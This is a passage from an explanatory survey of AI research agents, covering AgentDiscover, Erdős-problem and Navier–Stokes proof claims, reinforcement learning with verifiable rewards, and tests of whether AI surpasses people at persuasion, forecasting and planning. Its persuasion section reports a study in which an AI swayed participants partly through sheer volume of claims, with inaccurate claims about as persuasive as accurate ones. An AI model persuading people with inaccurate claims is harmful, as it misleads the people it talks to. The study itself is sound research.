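AlphaEvolve's designers fixed the rules for choosing which earlier programs the language model sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent, which looks up past attempts in a database, runs its own experiments, and submits a program to the verifier when it is ready. If the agent gets stuck, it records what it has learned and stops. A new session then starts with the same database but without the old session's reasoning.

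A second agent can read the transcripts of past sessions and write advice for the next one. The researchers tested this 15 times by continuing the same searches with and without the advice. The new session beat the previous best score within two attempts in 73% of cases with the advice and 33% without it.

The researchers compared AgentDiscover with three systems whose search follows a procedure designed by people (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) and with CORAL, in which agents direct the search, as they do in AgentDiscover. With every system using the same language model, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven of 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems and tied for the best on the other four. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be luck. The researchers also had to correct several verifiers from earlier work that had accepted programs that didn't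 do the task.

The researchers also entered AgentDiscover's programs in seven past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. These contests set problems for which a perfect answer is impractical to find, and rank programs by score. AgentDiscover would have come first in all seven. This may not show superhuman problem-solving, because the contests were over and the language model, Claude Opus 5, may have learned from published solutions. The model may also account for much of AgentDiscover's success, since CORAL, using the same model and budget, would have won three of the five contests in which the researchers ranked it. When the researchers included programs that people submitted after those five contests had ended, AgentDiscover came first in only two.

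The mathematical result is harder to dispute. Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside an interval of length ½. The "first autocorrelation inequality" concerns the ratio

maxₜ ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx ÷ (∫ f(x) dx)²

Mathematicians want to know how small this ratio can be. The ratio for any f is an upper bound on the answer, and a flat function gives 2. AgentDiscover found a function that gives 1.50274, about 0.005% lower than CORAL's 1.50282. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that this improves on the best published bound, and anyone can confirm the new bound by calculating the function's ratio. Both systems could search the web for earlier work.

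### Open problems on a fixed budget

Settling a question that mathematicians have worked on for decades is more impressive than improving the fifth digit of a bound. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of such questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 of the unsolved problems, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and importance.

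The verifier is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. It could use an offline library of papers but not the internet. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

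Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, including those in the test, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

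Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved it.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although the successful attempts look cheap on their own. The 172 attempts on the other 63 problems all failed. If Epoch AI had published only the successful attempts, readers would have got a very different idea of what the model can do.

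A model can fail even when it has a good idea, because it also has to write the proof in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

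According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Those efforts didn't follow the test's budget, so the 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's score of two.

### What has anyone checked in OpenAI's proofs?

Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

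Someone also has to check that the statement in Lean matches the question mathematicians were asking. Ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 needed this check. The company says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model produced the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the proofs in Lean. Bloom called these results "big news", though none had gone through peer review. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success.

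The largest claim came on 8 September, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

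OpenAI says its system, working on the Navier-Stokes problem, found a flow that breaks down, a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and reached the solution after 88 hours. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

The Clay Institute will accept a proof of any of four statements, labelled A to D, as an answer to its prize question. Proving A or B would show that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. If its example needs a nonzero force, the proof would answer the prize question but not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

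On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, which still had to hold up to further scrutiny. Two days later, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the result and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI published the Lean proof, so others can run the check themselves. A wrong proof is unlikely to pass the check. An error in how the problem is stated in Lean seems a bigger risk, but mathematicians can look for one by reading the statement and its definitions, without following the whole proof.

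Credit is also disputed. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. It later learned that their result concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and acknowledged that they had solved that problem first.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim, including the solutions that Epoch AI added to its list. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns the rest could contain errors. The results with Lean proofs are probably correct if the theorems are stated correctly in Lean. The others are only claims for now, even if their arguments look plausible.

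### When there is no automatic check

In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in the New York Times, reports the reply of a Copenhagen research group, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have been given part of the discovery. A laboratory test can show whether an enzyme works, but determining whose idea it was would require comparing what the group told Claude with what Claude added.

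Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, including writing and running the code, but the people who had written the papers rejected both results. Another model did about as badly on one of the two questions. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and the people judging the results may have preferred their own approach.

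### Does discovery follow the verifier?

A simple explanation for these results is that agents make discoveries where a machine can check their ideas quickly. Suppose one suggestion in 10,000 is an improvement. A program that checks one suggestion per second can test all 10,000 in under three hours, while an expert who needs a day for each would take 27 years. AlphaEvolve's language model can therefore be useful even if nearly all its suggestions fail. This reliance on automated checking also means the system can't take on tasks that need experiments by hand, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge.

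The explanation fits AlphaEvolve, AgentDiscover and the failures that Kirgis and colleagues report. But all five models in Epoch AI's test had the same verifier, and four of them solved nothing, so a verifier isn't enough. How much information the agent gets from the verifier may also matter. In the autocorrelation problem, a score of 1.51 shows that the agent is closer than it was at 1.52. Lean can confirm that a step of a proof is correct, but not that the step helps complete the proof.

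The Navier–Stokes proof fits less well. According to OpenAI, its agents found the argument before turning it into a Lean proof, so a complete formal check can't have guided the search. The agents ran code and exchanged millions of messages, and may have caught errors that way. The model may also have learned to recognise good arguments from earlier training on problems that a computer could check, in which case computer checking would still have helped, but much earlier.

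Hassabis says that DeepMind's "AI co-scientist", a group of agents that debate scientific ideas, read decades of literature and arrived at a hypothesis about antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing the same hypothesis. The agents had no automatic test for it, so an agent can have a good scientific idea without one. But the idea was new only to the agents, and the researchers, not the agents, confirmed it by experiment.

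Agents' known results may also be concentrated in problems with verifiers partly because those problems get more attention. Companies run agents on them because progress is easy to measure, and outsiders believe the results because they can check them. An equally good idea in history or economics might take years to gain acceptance. A fairer test would give the same agents problems of similar difficulty, with and without access to a verifier, and have experts judge the answers without knowing which ones were produced with a verifier.

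## Does reward training give language models new strategies or only sharpen old ones?

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start by learning from human writing, which may limit them to ideas people already have. Developers now also train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and researchers disagree about whether this second stage teaches a model anything new.

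### Is human data a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can make a model competent at many things but probably not superhuman at the most important ones, because human data does not contain discoveries that nobody has made, such as the proof of an unproved theorem. They also argue that when human experts reward answers before anyone tries them, the agent cannot learn strategies that the experts underrate.

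Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while an agent that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond these explanations by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton think agents must do the same, with rewards that come from results, such as the measured strength of a new material. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated 100 million more, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

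A model learns from many people at once, so it could combine what they know and outperform each of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) tested this in chess by training small language models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site, using only games by players rated up to a chosen limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

Majority voting explains how this can happen. Suppose ten players face the same position, and four find the best move while the other six each make a different mistake. A model that copies this mixture exactly will play the best move 40% of the time. But when a setting called temperature is low, the model nearly always chooses its most probable move. It will then play the best move almost every time, even if each of the ten players finds it in only 40% of positions.

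Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary in their setting. A model that reproduces the mixture exactly gets the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. The players must also make different mistakes. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players, and the researchers link this to less variety among the games.

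The chess result shows that imitation can produce a model better than the people it imitates. It doesn't show that the model has new strategies, because a vote can only pick a move that some of the voters would make. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists two other ways a model can exceed its sources. It can rely on different experts for different questions, or it can generalise from their separate knowledge to answer a question none of them could. If a model joined a fact known only to chemists with one known only to physicists, the result could be new to everybody. So a model trained on human data isn't strictly limited to what people already know, but Silver and Sutton are right that imitation gives it no way to find out whether such an idea is true.

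### Measuring what a model can reach

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call the model before this training the base model.

If the trained model answers more questions correctly, it may have learned new methods, or it may be using old ones more reliably. To separate these, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

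pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average. Take an invented set of two problems:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | about 0.997 |
| After reward training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does nearly three times as well as the base model. But it can never solve problem B, while the base model solves it about once in 50 attempts. The base model does better once each model gets seven attempts per problem, and it is almost certain to solve both problems within 256. The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one quick answer. AlphaEvolve's designers, who can generate thousands of suggestions and sort them with a verifier, might prefer the base model.

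Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion against versions trained with RLVR. They used six problem sets and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the set. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

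They also followed one 7-billion-weight model during training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With many attempts, the base model overtakes trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on these problems, three produced models that still matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. On an easier set of problems, all six did. The evidence is stronger that training improved results far more at one attempt than at 256.

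Yue and colleagues go further and say that the base model could already produce all the trained model's reasoning, but the evidence for that is weaker. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a subset of about 50 programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model did not. The researchers also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they checked this for only two problems.

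### How guessing distorts the test

When a problem has a short answer, a model can get it right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, but would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts (its pass@1024). With four-option multiple choice, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

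The base model probably benefits more from lucky guesses, because its answers vary more. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that reward training made final answers less varied in every comparison they ran. If neither model can work out the answer to a problem, the trained model may repeat one wrong answer 1,000 times while the base model tries hundreds of different numbers.

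Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed the problems that were easiest to guess. Among the remaining problems that each model solved and whose reasoning they could judge, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. Most of the successes they checked were therefore real, but the AIME samples are tiny. The programming results are more convincing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The crossing appears there too, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

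### When is a solution new to the model?

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so a base model could in principle produce any solution. A useful definition of a new strategy is therefore a solution that the base model would not produce in any feasible number of samples. Such a strategy is new to the model, but people may already know it.

What counts as feasible depends on the task. A million attempts may be affordable for a one-line answer, but at the $300 that Epoch AI allowed for each Erdős problem, even 1,000 attempts would cost $300,000. The number of attempts also limits what we can conclude from failure. If a model fails all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 16,384 failures, the upper limit is about 0.02%.

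Those larger budgets matter in the dispute over *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer. RLVR usually penalises a model for drifting too far from a fixed earlier version, so they periodically replaced that version with a newer one to let training continue. They reported that the model learned to solve puzzles on which its base model did poorly.

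Wu and colleagues, including four people who had worked on *ProRL*, retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colours, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and the base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle, so training had only made success more reliable on these puzzles. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a different graph-colouring set, ProRL still solved more than the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

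Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never did, and failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. If the two models were identical, chance should produce about as many gains as losses. Luck in sampling therefore doesn't explain why losses were more than three times as common as gains, though lucky guesses by the base model might explain part of the difference. Larger models changed less. One with 14 billion weights gained eight questions and lost 23.

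A falling pass@k can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while the model stopped solving others that it had solved before. Part of that gain is probably luck, because a model with a 0.5% chance of success fails 256 times in a row more than a quarter of the time, and would probably succeed if tested again. But the researchers also trained a model only on problems that it had failed eight times out of eight, and it then solved more problems than the base model on difficult tests when each had 256 attempts per problem. This is better evidence that training expanded what the model could solve, because the total also reflects any problems it stopped solving.

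*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training should preserve a model's ability to solve problems it solves only rarely, as well as reinforce its usual successes. A system that searches with a verifier gains most from those rare solutions.

### Getting the first success

The standard training method has a simple obstacle to learning anything new. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

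advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 15% of groups contain a correct solution. If the chance is one in 10,000, fewer than one group in 1,000 does.

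The basic form of RLVR samples only from the model itself, without the noise and search that AlphaGo Zero used. It therefore rarely tries anything that has a low probability under the model.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame the obstacle by giving partial credit. They turned a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape into a small programming language. They then wrote new puzzles in it, so the model could not have seen the solutions before. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.02%.

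The model did not improve when it was rewarded only for complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed. This soon stopped helping, but it had improved the model enough to occasionally pass them all. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved until it solved every test puzzle.

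This is the clearest case here of reward training producing solutions the base model couldn't reach, though part of what the model learned may have been how to use an unfamiliar language. Sun and colleagues also found that the gains carried over to harder versions of familiar problems, but mostly not to problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy on most problems that needed a new approach stayed near zero after training.

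A model can also get its first success by learning from a teacher's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability and showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them before each of three rounds of reward training. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment shows that a model may need only a few examples to start making progress, but it is not evidence that reward training discovers new methods, because those came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could exceed its base model's limits by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

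### Can new strategies come from old steps?

Sharpening old skills can also produce new strategies, because a long solution needs many correct steps. If a model gets each step right half the time, its chance of getting 20 in a row is about one in a million. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the chance for the whole solution rises to about 36%. The model can now produce a solution that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes this explanation for how RLVR can create new abilities.

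Experiments on combining skills partly support the view that reward training gives models new strategies. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game where the player must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. After reward training, models could solve larger games and use arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made by joining two others raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

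In *OMEGA*, by contrast, models trained on each skill separately rarely managed to combine them. This may be because their training never required it, while *Composition-RL* rewarded models for combining skills.

Combining skills a model already has does not seem to supply a step it lacks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised organising single numbers into a search tree, then had to do the same with points in several dimensions. The second task needs one extra operation, splitting the points along a chosen dimension, and practice on the first task helped little.

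In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this more directly by controlling which strategies they taught a model. Their puzzles used arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled labels. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. The researchers taught one copy of the model to work forwards, another backwards, and a third to use either method at random. They then rewarded all three for solving longer puzzles.

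The copy that knew both methods learned which one suited each puzzle, and got at least 95% right. The copy that only worked forwards levelled off at about 60%, and the one that only worked backwards at about 50%. Either could have earned more reward by also doing the steps in the other direction, but the researchers saw no new strategies emerge, not even one this simple. The model had only 1.5 billion weights and trained for at most 1,000 steps, so a larger model or longer training might do better.

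Studies of models' internals give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in reward training and then grew steadily. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs a model prefers but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both findings could be right, since the studies measured different things, and a new internal feature may not be a new strategy.

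In most of these experiments, a model wrote out an answer without feedback along the way. An agent with tools can try something, see the result, and change its plan. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied how many attempts an agent got and how many times it could interact with its surroundings. On tasks where the agent had to combine several actions, the trained agent's lead over its base model grew with more attempts instead of disappearing. If others confirm this, the limits that Yue and colleagues found may apply less to agents than to models that answer in one go. Testing the strongest agents this way would require their base models, which outsiders rarely have.

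## Would advanced agents surpass people across cognitive tasks in general?

The agents described so far did well at tasks that people chose for them, usually because a computer could score the results. To surpass people in general, they would also have to be better at tasks such as negotiating a contract, planning a hospital's rota and judging whether a witness is lying. Nobody can test every cognitive task, so the debate depends on how far it is possible to exceed human ability, and on a few tasks where the two sides expect different results.

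### Why the human level may not be special

Agents tend to improve steadily with more computing power, as Jones found in Hex. Similarly, language models' errors in predicting text shrink smoothly as developers add data, compute and weights. Neither trend depends on how good people are, so there is no obvious reason for either to stop at the human level. Either trend could stop for other reasons, such as a shortage of text. Better prediction of text also doesn't guarantee better decisions.

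Human cognitive ability seems to reflect the constraints of biology more than any general limit on thinking. A brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal at birth, and sends signals at little more than 100 metres per second. Evolution shaped it to help people survive and raise children, not to prove theorems or run airlines. A company that wants a more capable agent can fill a building with processors and run them for weeks. Human performance is therefore unlikely to be the best possible at most tasks.

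A single system may also learn many domains. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, while one language model can write code, proofs and advertisements. Arbital compares narrow AI programs to bees and beavers. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. A person could, and so could an agent that understood both. Real plans often require knowledge of several fields. Someone launching a new drug, for example, has to deal with chemistry, law and investors.

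These are good reasons to expect machines to exceed people at many tasks, but they don't show that machines can do so at every task.

### Where more thinking stops paying

Unlike noughts and crosses, Go is a rich domain, where more thinking keeps improving play. But whether a game is rich can depend on what counts as a move. Arbital notes that playing noughts and crosses against a real person is a different problem, because a player could distract or bribe the opponent.

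Some problems are too hard for anyone. Arbital describes a landscape with one peak in a perfectly flat valley, where a searcher has no clue which way to go. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key is similar, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys and a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about five billion billion years on average. Guessing a million times faster than a person would therefore be useless, though a clever agent might steal the key instead.

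Noise limits prediction. Forecasters often score themselves by the squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is noise, which a forecaster can reduce only by learning more. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecast scores 0.21 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22, so the better forecaster gains very little. However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a report in a language that few forecasters read would reveal whether the chance is really 0.95 or 0.45, and that these are equally likely. Someone who read it would score about 0.15 on average. An agent that gathers more information can therefore keep improving its score until only true randomness remains.

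Some tasks, such as running a charity or writing history, have no verifier to check the work quickly. This makes them harder to learn, but it doesn't limit how good an agent could be at them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave machines so much room to outperform people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They think noise already limits how well anyone can forecast such events. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

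### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The figures below show how much more each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings than a neutral chat did.

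| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All the human persuaders except the random online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. After they lost, 43 of them practised for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then did slightly better, but the improvement could have been luck. Across the main experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders reached the AI's average.

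The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell under these limits, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, more claims were associated with more persuasion. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. So the AI may not have chosen its arguments any better than the debaters did. Its advantage might shrink in speech, or among people who don't read long replies.

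The AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. After four and a half months, they found no effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new decision about donating.

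These results make it hard to believe that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a tiny sacrifice and changing one's mind about a policy is not a sacrifice. Testing it directly would mean trying to talk people into seriously harmful choices, which would be unethical.

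### Forecasting

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI models, and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the platform's seasonal cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that this was the first time an AI had won. The questions covered subjects such as oil prices and whether an American state would restrict building data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

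The cup is weak evidence that AI is better than the best human forecasters, because it covers only about four months and many of those forecasters didn't enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a more useful finding in July. On a regularly updated set of questions, it could not distinguish AI agents' performance from that of skilled human forecasters.

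A tie between AI and good human forecasters could mean that both have reached the limit set by noise, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that AI is passing the human level as it improves. If AI systems keep improving while good human forecasters stay where they are, the second explanation will look more likely. It is certainly possible to forecast better than ordinary people do. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which Hindustan Times describes, found that the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead.

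AI systems have two advantages over people that could help them improve further. First, they can read more. Preseen's agent read through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Second, they can practice on past events. Developers can give a system only the information that was available before an event, ask for a forecast, and repeat this with different instructions as often as they like, whereas a person who knows the outcome cannot forget it and try again.

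It is less clear how well AI systems answer conditional questions about choices, such as whether crime would rise if a city cut its police budget. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists still thought AI systems were worse than the top human forecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because the city either cuts the budget or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. So an agent could predict events very well and still give poor advice about what to do.

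### Planning with familiar and unfamiliar words

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually but doubts that language models will do it. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that an agent needs a model of the world that predicts the consequences of its actions, and that predicting text doesn't provide a good enough one.

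He has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, an answer of 5,000 words would be correct less than 1% of the time. The weak point is the assumption that the model never recovers from an error. Models that write complete proofs in Lean must be avoiding or correcting nearly all their errors, because a single wrong step makes a proof fail the check.

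Planning puzzles test LeCun's objection more directly. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a set of puzzles called Blocksworld. The model reads the rules for picking up and stacking blocks, then must list moves that turn one arrangement into another. A program checks whether the moves work. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, solved about a third of the puzzles, while about four in five people in a small comparison group produced a valid plan.

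The researchers also disguised the puzzle by changing its words but not its rules, so picking up a block might become "attack". A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules. GPT-4's success rate fell below 5% on the disguised version, so much of its performance on the ordinary version probably came from having read about blocks.

Later models did much better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves, it solved only about 24%.

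In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested three newer models on harder problems from a planning competition. When the problems used ordinary words, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All three models still did worse when the words were disguised, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

The improvement counts against the claim that language models cannot plan. It doesn't show that they have the kind of world model LeCun wants, because these puzzles state every rule in advance and a program can solve them without any information about what a block is. The gap between the two versions also matters for general superiority, because an agent that plans worse when the words are unfamiliar may struggle in a new field that people have written little about.

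### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test in which an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require no language or specialist knowledge. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, first-time human players solved all 135 games.

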